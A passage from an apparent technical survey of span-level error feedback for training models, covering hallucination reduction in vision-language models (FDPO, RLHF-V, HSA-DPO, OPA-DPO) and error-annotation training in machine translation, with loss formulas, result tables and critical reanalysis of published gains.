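The two versions of FDPO differ only in how they treat analysis: one ignores it, and the other penalises it along with the errors. InstructBLIP often ends a description with analysis such as "Overall, the image captures the hustle and bustle of a busy city street", which can't be checked and which few readers need. When analysis was penalised, truthful content stayed at about the original level at temperature 0 but fell to 58% at temperature 1, 17 points below the version that ignored analysis.

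The results were disappointing partly because analysis doesn't count towards the score, so removing it could not raise the score directly, but this doesn't explain the drop at temperature 1.

Gunjal and colleagues suspect that the penalty made the model keep writing. In InstructBLIP's descriptions, the token that ends the text often comes straight after the subjective sentence. If training makes that sentence less probable, the model reaches its usual stopping point less often. Its most likely alternative may be to add another descriptive sentence, even though it has already described most of what it can make out. The extra sentences then contain invented objects.

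Later work on another model makes this explanation more plausible. In *Less is More*, Yue, Zhang and Jin (2024) examined when LLaVA-1.5 ends a description. Adding noise to the image made the model more likely to stop, and joining a second image to the first made it less likely. They concluded that when the model stops depends on how completely its text covers what it can detect in the image.

They also trained the original LLaVA on different subsets of the data. Removing the fifth of the examples that most discouraged the model from stopping had the opposite effect to removing the fifth that discouraged it least.

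| Training data | Average length of descriptions | Descriptions with an invented object | Mentioned objects that are invented | Real objects mentioned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All examples | 57.8 | 35.4% | 13.8% | 64.8% |
| Without those that most discourage stopping | 45.5 | 27.0% | 10.6% | 58.9% |
| Without those that least discourage stopping | 100.6 | 46.6% | 18.9% | 68.6% |

The average length of the training texts hardly changed, so the effect came mainly from what the model learned about when to stop. The share of mentioned objects that were invented also rose, which suggests that the added text was less reliable than the rest, beyond the greater chance of error in any longer description. This supports the suspicion about FDPO but does not confirm it, because Yue and colleagues did not penalise closing sentences. Comparing the lengths of FDPO's descriptions with and without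 the penalty would test it more directly.

The same figures show that a hallucination rate per word does not fully correct for shorter descriptions. If errors cluster towards the end of a description, a model can lower its rate by stopping sooner, but it then leaves out real objects.

### More generic descriptions

Gunjal and colleagues noticed a related side effect in the version that worked. Its descriptions were "slightly more generic than before", and the researchers thought precision might have fallen. They did not measure informativeness, so it is unclear how much of the gain from 71% to 83% came from safer wording.

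Some of this is to be expected from the loss, which rewards accurate spans regardless of how detailed they are. Suppose the model is right 95% of the time when it mentions a busy street and 60% of the time when it says what a shop sells. At the start of training, true and false spans have equal and opposite effects on the model, so the net effect is proportional to 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 for the vague claim and 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 for the specific one. If the model can use the image to tell when the specific claim is true, it will learn to be right more often, but if it can't, it will learn to make the vague claim instead. Counting unmarked words as accurate may add to the effect, since stock openings such as "The image features" are almost always rewarded.

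### What should replace a false span

In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) argue that this kind of feedback is incomplete. Marking "beside two cyclists" as false shows that the words are wrong, but not that the kerb is empty. The model could learn to write "beside two pedestrians" instead, which is also false. For their own project, they asked annotators to supply the correct content.

The accurate spans partly address this objection. FDPO trains the model to make these true statements about the image more probable, and one of the four descriptions of an image may get right a detail that another got wrong. If a second description contains "next to an empty pavement", that span is a positive example. But FDPO never links it to the error, and the two spans follow different text, so the model has to generalise from one context to the other. InstructBLIP also wrote all the accurate spans,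 so if all four descriptions get the same detail wrong, the data contain no correct version of it.

*EFUF* (Xing, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar method that also works without pairs, and its results are evidence that accurate spans can replace corrections. The method uses CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image, to sort parts of sentences into true and false according to the objects they mention. Training then makes the true parts more probable and the false parts less probable. Human judges found hallucinations in 69% of MiniGPT4's responses before training and 39% afterwards. With the same kind of training on whole responses, the figure was 56%, which is some evidence that smaller units helped.

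But the span training also made the text fragmented and hard to read. Xing and colleagues restored fluency by adding a third loss that trained the model on complete responses with high CLIP scores. The hallucination rate then rose to 45%, still well below the starting point, and GPT-4 rated the model's informativeness at 87.5, compared with 86.7 for the original model. So a model can learn to hallucinate less from marks on its own text, without corrections, and remain as informative.

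FDPO may need less of this repair. Its push against false spans fades, unlike that of the gradient ascent EFUF used, and its accurate spans include most of the connecting words that hold a description together. But neither feature supplies a missing fact, so for the bus at the empty kerb, someone would still have to write that the kerb is empty.

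## RLHF-V: correcting false spans and giving them more weight (2023)

RLHF-V's annotators rewrote each false span to match the image, for example by writing that the kerb was empty. The original and corrected responses formed a preference pair. Yu and colleagues, most of them at Tsinghua University, then trained an image model on these pairs with dense DPO, a version of DPO that gives the corrected words more weight than the rest.

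### Why the annotators corrected instead of ranking

Yu and colleagues split the difference between a preferred and a rejected response into three parts:

Y = Y_p + Y_s + Y_n.

Y_p is what people actually prefer, such as accuracy about the image. Y_s is a shallow bias, a feature that is more common in preferred responses but played no part in the judgement, such as frequent use of certain words. Y_n is noise from wording, since there are many ways to describe a bus. A model should learn only Y_p. If it learns Y_s, it picks up an irrelevant habit. Y_n doesn't bias the model in any particular direction, but it obscures the real preference, so the model needs more preference pairs to learn it.

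When annotators rank two separately written descriptions, the pair still contains all three parts. One description may invent two cyclists, while the other gets the colour of the bus wrong. Yu and colleagues found that annotators often disagree about such cases, and even a clear ranking doesn't show the model what a correct description would be. A correction changes "A red bus is parked beside two cyclists" to "A red bus is parked beside an empty kerb" and leaves the other words unchanged, which removes most of the noise.

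Corrections can still introduce bias. If annotators usually delete invented objects, the chosen responses will mention fewer things, and the model can learn to mention less instead of interpreting the image more accurately.

The dataset has about 1,400 prompts, some from an existing collection of instructions and some that GPT-4 wrote to ask for image descriptions. The responses came from Muffin, the model that Yu and colleagues wanted to improve. Corrected responses averaged 64.4 words and 2.65 corrected spans, or about 3,700 corrections in all. Of these, 41.2% concerned objects, 20.3% positions, 16.5% numbers and 10.0% attributes. Actions and other errors made up the rest.

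### The dense DPO score

Dense DPO replaces the log-ratio of a response with a weighted average over its tokens. With a_t as the log-ratio of token t, the score is

s = (1/N) × (sum of a_t over unchanged tokens + γ × sum of a_t over corrected tokens),

where N is the number of unchanged tokens plus γ times the number of corrected tokens. In the rejected response, the "corrected" tokens are the false ones that the annotator replaced. The loss is −log σ(m), as in ordinary DPO, with m = β × (score of the chosen response − score of the rejected response). Yu and colleagues set γ to 5 and β to 0.5.

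In a response with 60 unchanged and 5 corrected tokens, the corrected tokens make up 5/65 of the total weight, or 7.7%, if all tokens are weighted equally. With γ at 5, N is 60 + 25 = 85 and their share rises to 25/85, or 29.4%. Each corrected token then has a weight of about 0.059 and each unchanged token about 0.012.

These shares exaggerate the difference from ordinary DPO. As with the corrected bridge date, the contributions of words that appear in both responses largely cancel, so most of the training signal falls on the corrections even without extra weight.

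The normaliser N stops longer responses from scoring higher for their length alone, but it also shrinks every weight. At the same β, the initial gradient on a corrected token in the example is about 17 times smaller than under ordinary DPO, though it takes longer to fade.

Words before an edit no longer cancel when the two responses have different values of N. If the annotator simply deletes the five false tokens, N is 60 for the chosen response and 85 for the rejected one. A word before the deletion then has a weight of 1/60 in the chosen response and 1/85 in the rejected one. Training therefore raises that word's probability slightly, with about a twelfth of the force that lowers the probability of each deleted token.

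Yu and colleagues made two further changes to Muffin's training. They fine-tuned it on VQAv2, a large set of short questions about images with answers from people. They also stopped cropping training images at random, because a crop can remove an object that the accompanying text mentions, which teaches the model to describe things that aren't in the image.

### Taking the headline apart

In the main test, annotators marked errors in responses to 146 prompts, a mix of image-description tasks and short questions. The counts below were calculated from the published percentages.

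| Training | Responses with any error | Object errors | Position errors | Number errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original Muffin | 109 (74.7%) | 49 (33.6%) | 24 (16.4%) | 38 (26.0%) |
| VQAv2 questions only | 95 (65.1%) | 50 (34.3%) | 25 (17.1%) | 25 (17.1%) |
| Corrections with ordinary DPO | 84 (57.5%) | 32 (21.9%) | 17 (11.6%) | 17 (11.6%) |
| Corrections with dense DPO | 81 (55.5%) | 32 (21.9%) | 11 (7.5%) | 21 (14.4%) |

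The abstract reports a 34.8% cut in hallucination, measured on object errors, which fell from 33.6% of responses to 21.9%. Responses with any kind of error fell by 26%, from 109 to 81. Fine-tuning on VQAv2, which involves no preference data, accounted for 14 of the 28 responses in that reduction. Training on the corrections with ordinary DPO accounted for another 11, and using dense DPO instead accounted for the remaining 3.

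Training on VQAv2 questions did not reduce object errors, and all of the improvement in them came with the corrected pairs. The weighting made no difference to object errors. With it, six fewer responses had position errors and four more had number errors, but another set of prompts could easily reverse this pattern. Ordinary DPO also lacks the normaliser, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the extra weight on corrected words. Image cropping mattered more, as responses with an error rose from 81 to 87 when Yu and colleagues restored it.

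On Object HalBench, an automatic test on 300 photographs, the share of Muffin's descriptions with an invented object fell from 50.5% to 12.2%, slightly below the 13.6% for GPT-4V, OpenAI's image model at the time. But GPT-4V mentioned 2.1 times as many objects per response, so it had more chances to be wrong. On other measures of helpfulness, Muffin's informativeness score rose from 33.4 to 40.0 on one benchmark, but its score for detailed description fell from 79.7 to 75.3 on another.

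Yu and colleagues also report that RLHF-V was less likely to invent objects because they are typical of a scene, such as a person in a street. They measured how often responses mentioned common objects that were not in the image, first over all images and then in scenes where those objects are typical. Averaged over four kinds of scene, the rate rose from 21.8% to 31.0% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 3.9% to 5.6% for RLHF-V. They interpreted RLHF-V's smaller rise, 1.7 points against 9.2, as robustness. Relative to the starting rates, however, both rises were about 43%, so the scene influenced RLHF-V's errors just as much, although RLHF-V made far fewer of them.

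### Corrections against rankings

To compare corrections with ordinary rankings, Yu and colleagues trained the same model on 2,200 ranked pairs about hallucination from another project, LLaVA-RLHF. Training on only 200 corrected responses gave a similar hallucination rate.

This is good evidence for corrected data, though counting pairs overstates the saving. Crowdworkers in the Fine-Grained RLHF project took as long to mark and correct one answer as to make six comparisons. At that rate, 200 corrections would take as long as 1,200 comparisons, which reduces the saving from 91% to about 45%. The ranked pairs also came from a project built around another model, so some of the difference may be due to which model's mistakes the pairs contain.

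### Severity weights from AI feedback

HSA-DPO replaced the annotators with models and made the weight depend on how serious the errors are. Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision Language Models*, had GPT-4 and GPT-4V judge responses sentence by sentence. Each false sentence received a severity score of 1 for a minor detail, 2 for a noticeable error or 3 for one that changes a reader's understanding of the scene. They then trained an open model to make the same judgements, and LLaVA-1.5 rewrote the responses in which this detector found errors.

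The loss is

L = −log σ(β × (log-ratio of the chosen response − S × log-ratio of the rejected response)),

where S is the average severity over all sentences and a correct sentence counts as 0. Although the marks are on sentences, S is a single weight for the whole rejected response. It rises with severity, as intended, but it is often below the weight of 1 in ordinary DPO. A five-sentence description with one major error has an S of 3/5, or 0.6. Training then pushes the shared opening words up, or down if S is above 1.

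The results below are for LLaVA-1.5. The last two columns come from AMBER, a benchmark of 1,004 images with labelled objects. Coverage is the share of those objects that the descriptions mention.

| Training | Descriptions with an invented object (Object HalBench) | Responses with a hallucination (AMBER) | Coverage (AMBER) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 46.3% | 36.4% | 51.0% |
| Feedback on whole responses from GPT-4V | 17.0% | 27.3% | 53.6% |
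| Detected and rewritten errors, ordinary DPO | 6.7% | 15.5% | 47.8% |
| Detected and rewritten errors, severity weight | 5.3% | 13.4% | 47.3% |

The rewritten pairs account for 39.6 of the 41.0 points gained on Object HalBench, and the severity weight for the other 1.4. Finding the errors first was essential. When the rewriting model received the responses without the detector's marks, 42.1% of descriptions still had an invented object after training. The marks helped mainly by showing the rewriter what to correct. As in RLHF-V, the corrections improved results more than the weights did.

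The advantage over whole-response feedback is harder to interpret, because that feedback raised coverage while the rewritten pairs lowered it. In the same comparison, RLHF-V had the lowest coverage of any model with a reported figure, at 46.1%. There is no figure for the original Muffin, so the training's contribution to this low coverage is unknown.

### Can a model learn words it would not write?

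When Yu and colleagues fine-tuned their finished model on 1,200 long image descriptions by GPT-4V, it mentioned 1.8 times as many objects as before. The share of responses with an error rose from 55.5% to 75.3%, slightly higher than the original Muffin's. They concluded that training text should match what a model can recognise in an image.

In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) raise a related objection to corrections. Text is on-policy if the reference model could plausibly have produced it, and off-policy if the reference model gives it almost no probability. They argue that the policy can't learn off-policy corrections because DPO keeps it close to the reference model.

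The fading factor σ(−m) causes this. Suppose the reference model gives a corrected phrase a probability of one in a quadrillion, and training raises it a billionfold, to one in a million. The phrase's log-ratio is then about 21. With β at 0.1 and everything else unchanged, the factor drops from 0.5 to 0.11. The loss then treats the pair as nearly learned, although the model would still almost never write the phrase.

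The argument holds only to a degree. A language model gives every phrase some probability, and many corrections are as ordinary as writing "one" instead of "two". Dense DPO should also be less affected than ordinary DPO, because its normaliser slows the fading. With RLHF-V's settings and the 65-token response above, the same billionfold rise in the probability of a five-token correction would reduce the factor only to about 0.35.

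For their own method, OPA-DPO, Yang and colleagues had GPT-4V correct responses with as few changes as possible. They fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on the corrected responses and good reference answers, which made the corrections on-policy. They then began preference training with the fine-tuned model as the new reference model. Following RLHF-V, they also gave more weight to the sentences that GPT-4V had marked as wrong. The table shows the results on AMBER for the 7-billion-parameter model with 4,800 samples.

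| Training | Responses with a hallucination | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 34.7% | 51.6% |
| Fine-tuning only | 23.2% | 52.8% |
| Preference training only | 22.6% | 48.0% |
| Both, without the weights | 12.6% | 46.2% |
| Both, with the weights | 11.6% | 47.9% |

Adding the fine-tuning stage to preference training halved the errors at the same coverage, so this gain did not come from naming fewer objects. It is less certain that the gain came from putting the corrections on-policy. The two stages cut the error rate by 11.5 and 12.1 points separately and by 23.1 points together, about what two independent improvements would produce. The 13-billion-parameter model fits the on-policy explanation better, because its combined cut was 19.0 points, while the separate cuts add up to 14.7.

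The weights again had a small effect, lowering the rate by 1.0 point in the smaller model and 1.8 points in the larger one, far less than the fine-tuning stage did.

RLHF-V's corrections have also done little for models that did not write the original responses. When Yu and colleagues applied their data and method to the first LLaVA model, its hallucination rate fell by only 5.9% in relative terms. In *P²-DPO*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained three models on the human corrections with ordinary DPO and measured the share of AMBER responses that contained a hallucination. The share fell from 36.4% to 34.5% for LLaVA-1.5-7B, but rose from 39.1% to 39.5% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and from 29.0% to 29.3% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The Qwen models improved slightly on some other tests.

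Zhang and colleagues blame off-policy data. They scored how well each pair agreed with the base model's preferences, and 68.3% of the RLHF-V pairs had a negative score. But a useful correction should score negative, since it replaces something the model was likely to generate. A simpler explanation is that the rejected responses contain another model's mistakes, and lowering the probability of an error doesn't help if Qwen2.5-VL would not have made it.

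### Results in 2026

Recent work on image models has moved towards preference pairs in which the model being trained writes both responses. *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs* (Nam and Jeong, 2026) has the model caption an image several times, and an image generator draws a new picture from each caption. A larger model compares these pictures with the original and lists the objects that keep recurring. The model being trained then writes eight new descriptions with this list as a hint, and the larger model picks the best and the worst. Training uses ordinary DPO, with no marked spans or token weights.

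Nam and Jeong compared the methods on LLaVA-1.5-13B.

| Training | Source of the chosen responses | Descriptions with an invented object (Object HalBench) | Responses with a hallucination (AMBER) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 44.6% | 28.1% |
| HSA-DPO | Rewritten by a model after error detection | 5.0% | 12.2% |
| OPA-DPO | Corrected by GPT-4V, plus reference answers | 6.0% | 9.4% |
| Nam and Jeong | Written by the model itself | 2.6% | 9.2% |

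The best results no longer require anyone to mark false spans, although OPA-DPO remains about as good on AMBER. Nam and Jeong also provide some of the clearest evidence that it matters which model writes the training descriptions. They kept the hints for LLaVA-1.5-7B the same but had stronger models write the descriptions. The average hallucination score fell from 25.2 before training to 3.7 with the model's own descriptions, and to between 11.2 and 16.0 with those from other models. Text from other models therefore still helped, contrary to the strictest version of the on-policy argument, but much less.

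Newer models have less room for improvement. The same method reduced the average score of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 9.5 to 8.2 and that of InternVL3.5-8B from 8.7 to 6.8.

Weighting is still used, but some methods now apply it to whole pairs. *DA-DPO* (Qiu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) estimates how easily existing models can tell the chosen response from the rejected one, then uses a larger β for the easy pairs so that the policy does not drift far to fit them. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, this lowered the share of AMBER responses with a hallucination from 35.7% under ordinary DPO to 28.0%, while coverage fell from 58.4% to 57.4%. Accuracy on GQA, a test of general visual reasoning, fell from 62.0% to 45.3% under ordinary DPO, but only to 59.8% under DA-DPO.

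The same study is relevant to RLHF-V's choice of data, because minimal corrections produce pairs that are hard to tell apart. Qiu and colleagues divided their training pairs into quarters by difficulty and trained a model on each. When they measured difficulty with CLIP, models trained on the two harder quarters invented objects in 41% to 43% of descriptions, compared with 51% to 53% for the two easier quarters. They found no clear pattern when they measured difficulty with another model. However, near-identical responses can destabilise DPO.

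Most of these comparisons do not show how much of the improvement comes from naming fewer objects. Lee (2026), in *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?*, measured this for four public versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B trained on preferences. The original model named 80.5% of the real object types in a set of photographs, and the trained versions named between 65.1% and 76.2%. Without further training, Lee then raised the original model's probability of stopping at each step until it named as many real objects as each trained version. For three of the four versions, on two sets of photographs, stopping early reproduced between 58% and 86% of the reduction in invented objects. The fourth version had no measurable advantage over the original model stopped early.

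The trained versions wrote 75 to 93 words per description, compared with 90 for the original, but mentioned fewer kinds of object, which a check on length would have missed. When Lee matched the models by length instead, early stopping reproduced at most 24% of the reduction.

Lee did not test RLHF-V, HSA-DPO or OPA-DPO. On AMBER, HSA-DPO and the 7-billion-parameter version of OPA-DPO each lowered coverage by 3.7 points, so some of their advantage over the original models could also disappear at equal coverage.

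## Training with Annotations: professional error marks in machine translation (2025)

Machine translation had many professional error marks before researchers began marking chat answers. In *Learning from others' mistakes*, Zhang, Dadkhahi and colleagues (2025) trained translation models directly on these marks using Training with Annotations (TWA). Like the fine-grained DPO (FDPO) of the M-HalDetect project, TWA needs no reward model or preference pairs. It differs from FDPO in how it penalises an error span and how it treats the correct text that follows.

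### Why translators were already marking errors

Translation companies started counting errors in the 1990s, when software firms wanted a score for deciding whether to accept a translation. Lommel, Burchardt and Uszkoreit (2013), in *Multidimensional Quality Metrics*, describe two schemes that spread widely, one for software and one for car service manuals. Their EU-funded project compared more than twenty schemes and merged them into Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a catalogue of over 100 error types from which each project picks the ones it needs. Translation suits this marking because the source text fixes the meaning, so a reviewer can usually point to the words that depart from it.

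In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) adapted MQM for research at Google. They took texts from WMT, a yearly conference where research groups submit translations of the same material, and collected ten translations of each text, some by human translators. Three professional translators then marked up to five errors in each segment, usually a sentence. They highlighted each error as narrowly as possible and gave it a type, such as mistranslation or grammar, and a severity.

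| Severity | Meaning | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Major | Could confuse or mislead the reader | 5 |
| Minor | Noticeable, but the meaning survives | 1 (0.1 for punctuation) |
| Neutral | A matter of the reviewer's taste | 0 |

A segment too garbled to analyse gets a weight of 25. A segment's score is the sum of its error weights, averaged over the translators. The marks were collected to rank translation systems, but they also provided training data, covering over 100,000 segments translated from English to German or Chinese to English.

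When a translation leaves something out, the translator highlights the missing words in the source, so the translation contains no tokens to penalise for the omission during training.

### The loss on an error span

TWA sorts the tokens of a translation into three groups:

- error span: L = −log(1 − P), where P is the product of the probabilities of the span's tokens
- correct token before any error: L = −log p, the usual loss for imitating a text
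- correct token after an error: no loss.

The span loss is a form of unlikelihood training. *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) describes the original version, which applied −log(1 − p) to single tokens to stop models from repeating themselves. TWA applies it to the whole span, so the model has to learn which tokens in the span to avoid.

Suppose a Chinese sentence means "The fair opened in Guangzhou in April" and a system translates it as "The fair opened in Hong Kong in April." A professional translator marks "Hong Kong" as an error. The table gives illustrative probabilities and the resulting training push on each token's raw score. A positive push makes the token more likely.

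| | The | fair | opened | in | Hong | Kong | in | April | . |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.99 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| Push with the span loss | +0.10 | +0.50 | +0.20 | +0.10 | −0.39 | −0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Push with a loss on each error token | +0.10 | +0.50 | +0.20 | +0.10 | −0.40 | −0.99 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the marked span, P is 0.4 × 0.99 = 0.396 and the loss is −log(0.604), or 0.50. Every token in the span gets the same coefficient on its log-probability, P/(1 − P) = 0.66. The penalty on a token's raw score is that coefficient times 1 − p, where p is the token's own probability. "Hong" (p = 0.4) takes nearly all of the penalty because "Kong" (p = 0.99) was almost certain once "Hong" was there.

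A separate loss on each token would do the opposite. Its push equals p, so it would fall hardest on "Kong" and teach the model to break up a correct name. FDPO also avoids this problem, because its loss depends only on the total log-probability of the span. Zhang and colleagues compared each token's rank in the model's vocabulary before and after training. In the examples they plotted, the tokens that lost rank within an error span varied from sentence to sentence, in ways that would be hard to write down as a rule.

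The penalty depends on how likely the model is to make the error. If training lowers the probability of "Hong" to 0.05, the coefficient falls from 0.66 to 0.05. An error that the model would hardly ever make is barely penalised, even at the start of training. This is useful when the marked text comes from other systems, as it did here, and it avoids the wasted training that probably limited the benefit of RLHF-V's data for newer models. FDPO lacks this filter because it starts with the same coefficient for every false span.

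The words "in April." are correct, but FDPO would still reinforce them after a mistake, while TWA ignores them. Ignoring later text also helps when that text is correct only because of the error. For example, a wrong German noun can change the gender of the articles and pronouns after it, which would then be wrong with the right noun.

### Results against filtering and DPO

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned on submissions to earlier WMT rounds that had been marked for errors. Tokens inside error spans made up 11.0% of the average German translation and 13.6% of the average English one. The submissions were better on average than the base model's output, so fine-tuning on them should help even without the error marks.

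The researchers chose checkpoints on the 2022 WMT texts and tested them on those from 2023, with 600 examples for English to German and 2,000 for Chinese to English. They scored the translations with two automatic metrics. MetricX-23 is an error score, so lower is better, and it was trained on MQM marks from 2020 and 2021. COMET-20, where higher is better, was not trained on those marks.

The comparison methods used the marks in coarser ways. For DPO, the researchers summed the error weights in each translation and paired any two translations of the same source whose totals differed. Filtered fine-tuning kept only the error-free submissions and the human reference translations. Whole-translation TWA trained the model to imitate error-free translations and applied an unlikelihood penalty to every other translation as a whole.

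| Training | Data | MetricX, German | COMET, German | MetricX, English | COMET, English |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 4.203 | 0.429 | 4.938 | 0.066 |
| Fine-tuning | Submissions | 3.573 | 0.481 | 4.253 | 0.255 |
| DPO | Submissions | 3.792 | 0.455 | 4.072 | 0.113 |
| TWA | Submissions | 2.944 | 0.507 | 4.091 | 0.277 |
| Fine-tuning | With references | 3.159 | 0.491 | 4.094 | 0.271 |
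| DPO | With references | 3.564 | 0.442 | 4.063 | 0.113 |
| Filtered fine-tuning | With references | 2.950 | 0.499 | 4.004 | 0.289 |
| Whole-translation TWA | With references | 3.158 | 0.485 | 3.993 | 0.284 |
| TWA | With references | 2.882 | 0.513 | 3.965 | 0.290 |

DPO did worse than plain fine-tuning in German, although it had more information. In Chinese to English, DPO scored level with TWA on the submissions by MetricX, but barely above the base model by COMET. TWA also imitates good text directly, while DPO only widens the gap between two translations, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of where the signal falls.

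Filtering, which discards every translation with an error, is the stronger baseline. With references available, it achieved about 95% of TWA's improvement in German on MetricX, though the remaining difference was statistically significant. The error marks look more valuable without references. In German, TWA trained on the submissions alone matched filtered fine-tuning that also used references, but in Chinese to English it did not.

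Whole-translation TWA was meant to show what the position of the marks adds, but it is a weak control. If its penalty has the same form as the span loss, the penalty has almost no effect. A 39-token translation with a probability of 0.8 per token has a total probability P of about 0.0002, and the coefficient is just as small.

### What the marks contributed

The ablation is more informative because it adds one part at a time on the same submissions.

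| Training | MetricX, German | COMET, German | MetricX, English | COMET, English |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4.203 | 0.429 | 4.938 | 0.066 |
| Imitate all tokens | 3.573 | 0.481 | 4.253 | 0.255 |
| Leave out error tokens | 3.488 | 0.487 | 4.120 | 0.283 |
| Also penalise error spans | 3.325 | 0.495 | 4.088 | 0.284 |
| Also ignore correct text after an error | 2.944 | 0.507 | 4.091 | 0.277 |

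In German, half of the gain on MetricX came from imitating better systems, which needs no error marks. Masking error tokens contributed 7%, the penalty 13%, and ignoring the text after an error 30%. Each step brought a statistically significant improvement on both MetricX and COMET. In Chinese to English, imitation accounted for 81% of the gain and masking for most of the rest. The penalty made no detectable difference, and ignoring later text slightly lowered the COMET score.

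Where the marks helped most, the largest part of their benefit therefore came from knowing where a translation first went wrong. Part of this benefit may come from filtering, because a translation with an early error now supplies only a few words to imitate, while an error-free one supplies all of its words. This shifts the training mix towards better translations. Dropping the same number of tokens from the ends of randomly chosen translations would keep the quality mix unchanged and show how much of the gain depends on the error.

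The form of the penalty also mattered. When Zhang and colleagues replaced −log(1 − P) with log P, the gradient ascent that produced gibberish in *Negative Preference Optimization*, MetricX (lower is better) rose to 3.477 in German and to 4.730 in Chinese to English, where the model was worse than one that had imitated every error.

### Severity as a reward

Other translation projects used reinforcement learning to include error severity in the training signal. In *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings*, Ramos, Almeida and colleagues (2024) used xCOMET, a model that predicts error spans and their severity, and gave each token a reward based on its label. They tried five reward scales on English-to-French translation. The last column shows scores from COMET-22, a newer version of the metric above, with 100 as the best score.

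| Reward scale | Correct | Minor | Major | Critical | COMET-22 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning only | – | – | – | – | 86.01 |
| Any error counts the same | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 85.87 |
| MQM-style weights | 0 | −1 | −5 | −25 | 85.97 |
| MQM-style, all positive | 25 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 82.20 |
| Gradual, all negative | −1 | −2 | −4 | −8 | 85.90 |
| Gradual, all positive | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 87.17 |

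The usual weights, designed to rank systems, gave no improvement on this metric. Ramos and colleagues attribute the winning scale's success to its gradual steps, but the negative scale also doubles at every step and did no better than fine-tuning. The winning scale has its widest gap between correct words and minor errors and its narrowest between major and critical errors, so its success is weak evidence that grading errors by severity helps.

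The evidence on where to place the reward is better. In one comparison, the sentence-level reward was a weighted average of the same predicted marks used for the token-level rewards, so the two methods differed mainly in where the reward was applied. Token-level rewards led to higher COMET-22 scores for all three models trained for English to German, by 0.7 to 2.3 points. When professional translators judged the output, token-level rewards showed a smaller benefit over a sentence-level xCOMET reward. The two methods scored about the same on 200 mostly short examples, and the token-level version led by 2.3 points out of 100 on a set with longer texts.

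These gains came from rather poor error marks. In *Tagged Span Annotation for Detecting Translation Errors in Reasoning LLMs*, Yeom, Ryu and colleagues (2025) tested how well systems mark the right characters, using an F1 score that combines missed and false marks. On one test, a larger version of xCOMET scored about 17 out of 100, and their own system, built on OpenAI's o3, scored about 27.

By 2026 span rewards had been used to train a widely released model. In *TranslateGemma Technical Report*, the Google Translate Research Team (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter error-marking model on MQM data from 2020 to 2023 and added its token-level signal, with the standard weights, to rewards for the whole translation. In a human MQM evaluation of ten language pairs, the largest TranslateGemma model clearly beat the Gemma 3 model it started from in seven, was level in the two pairs into German,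 and did worse from Japanese to English, where it mistranslated names. The team also fine-tuned on translations selected from Gemini's output and used several other rewards, and the report has no run without the span signal. *StalePO* (2026) instead applies token-level preference optimisation to old corrections of machine translations.

### From translations to open-ended answers

The span loss should carry over fairly well, and it tolerates slightly loose marks. If the translator had marked "in Hong Kong", the extra "in" would have received a push of only −0.06. But marking a whole sentence would nearly remove the penalty, because ten tokens with a probability of 0.7 each have a joint probability P of only 0.03. Annotators who can say only that a paragraph is misleading would therefore provide very little training signal for TWA, however serious the problem.

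Ignoring everything after an error would discard a larger share of the correct text in long answers. If each claim has a 10% chance of being wrong, an answer with ten claims keeps about 65% of its correct claims as examples, and one with thirty keeps about 32%. The token that ends the text would count as a positive example only in error-free answers, which tend to be short. TWA could therefore teach a chat model to stop early. The source text limits this risk in translation, because a shortened translation is visibly incomplete and will score lower on a metric that compares it with a reference, but an open question doesn't determine how long its answer should be.

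Much of TWA's gain came from imitating systems better than the base model, and chat training may also lack such a source of good text. If a chat model writes the answers that people mark, it learns less from imitating its own correct words, so most of the improvement has to come from the marks. Zhang and colleagues leave training on a model's own output to future work.

Expertise is harder to replace. Freitag and colleagues had professionals and crowd workers score the same translations on the same seven-point scale. The professionals scored every human translation above every machine translation in both language pairs, but the crowd workers did not. The experiment tested scoring rather than error marking, but someone who can't tell a good translation from a bad one is unlikely to mark the right words. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) found that even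 when human annotators had a source text to check against, the overlap between their error spans reached an F1 of at most 0.51 out of 1. An annotator marking an answer about history or medicine must also find the facts to check it against.

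## Liked and disliked spans turned into a chain of rewrites (2025)

In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) collected feedback on open-ended answers that should draw on a document. Annotators had the document, which made the answers easier to check. They highlighted what they liked and disliked and gave their reasons. The model that had written the answer then fixed one disliked span at a time, and each fix produced a new preference pair, so the feedback could guide training without token weights. RLHF-V also turned corrections into preference pairs, but its annotators wrote the corrections themselves.

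### Collecting the marks

The documents were Yelp reviews, news articles, Wikipedia pages and research papers on AI. GPT-4.1 wrote five demanding questions about each document, such as a request for a staff training programme based on a restaurant review. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, then answered each question twice with that document in its prompt.

In a pilot, three annotators explained in their own words what they liked and disliked in 100 answers. The researchers turned these explanations into a checklist with 20 reasons for liking a span and 19 for disliking one, such as a factual error, needless repetition or a lack of depth. Four other annotators then highlighted spans in pairs of answers, ticked reasons and chose the better answer in each pair.

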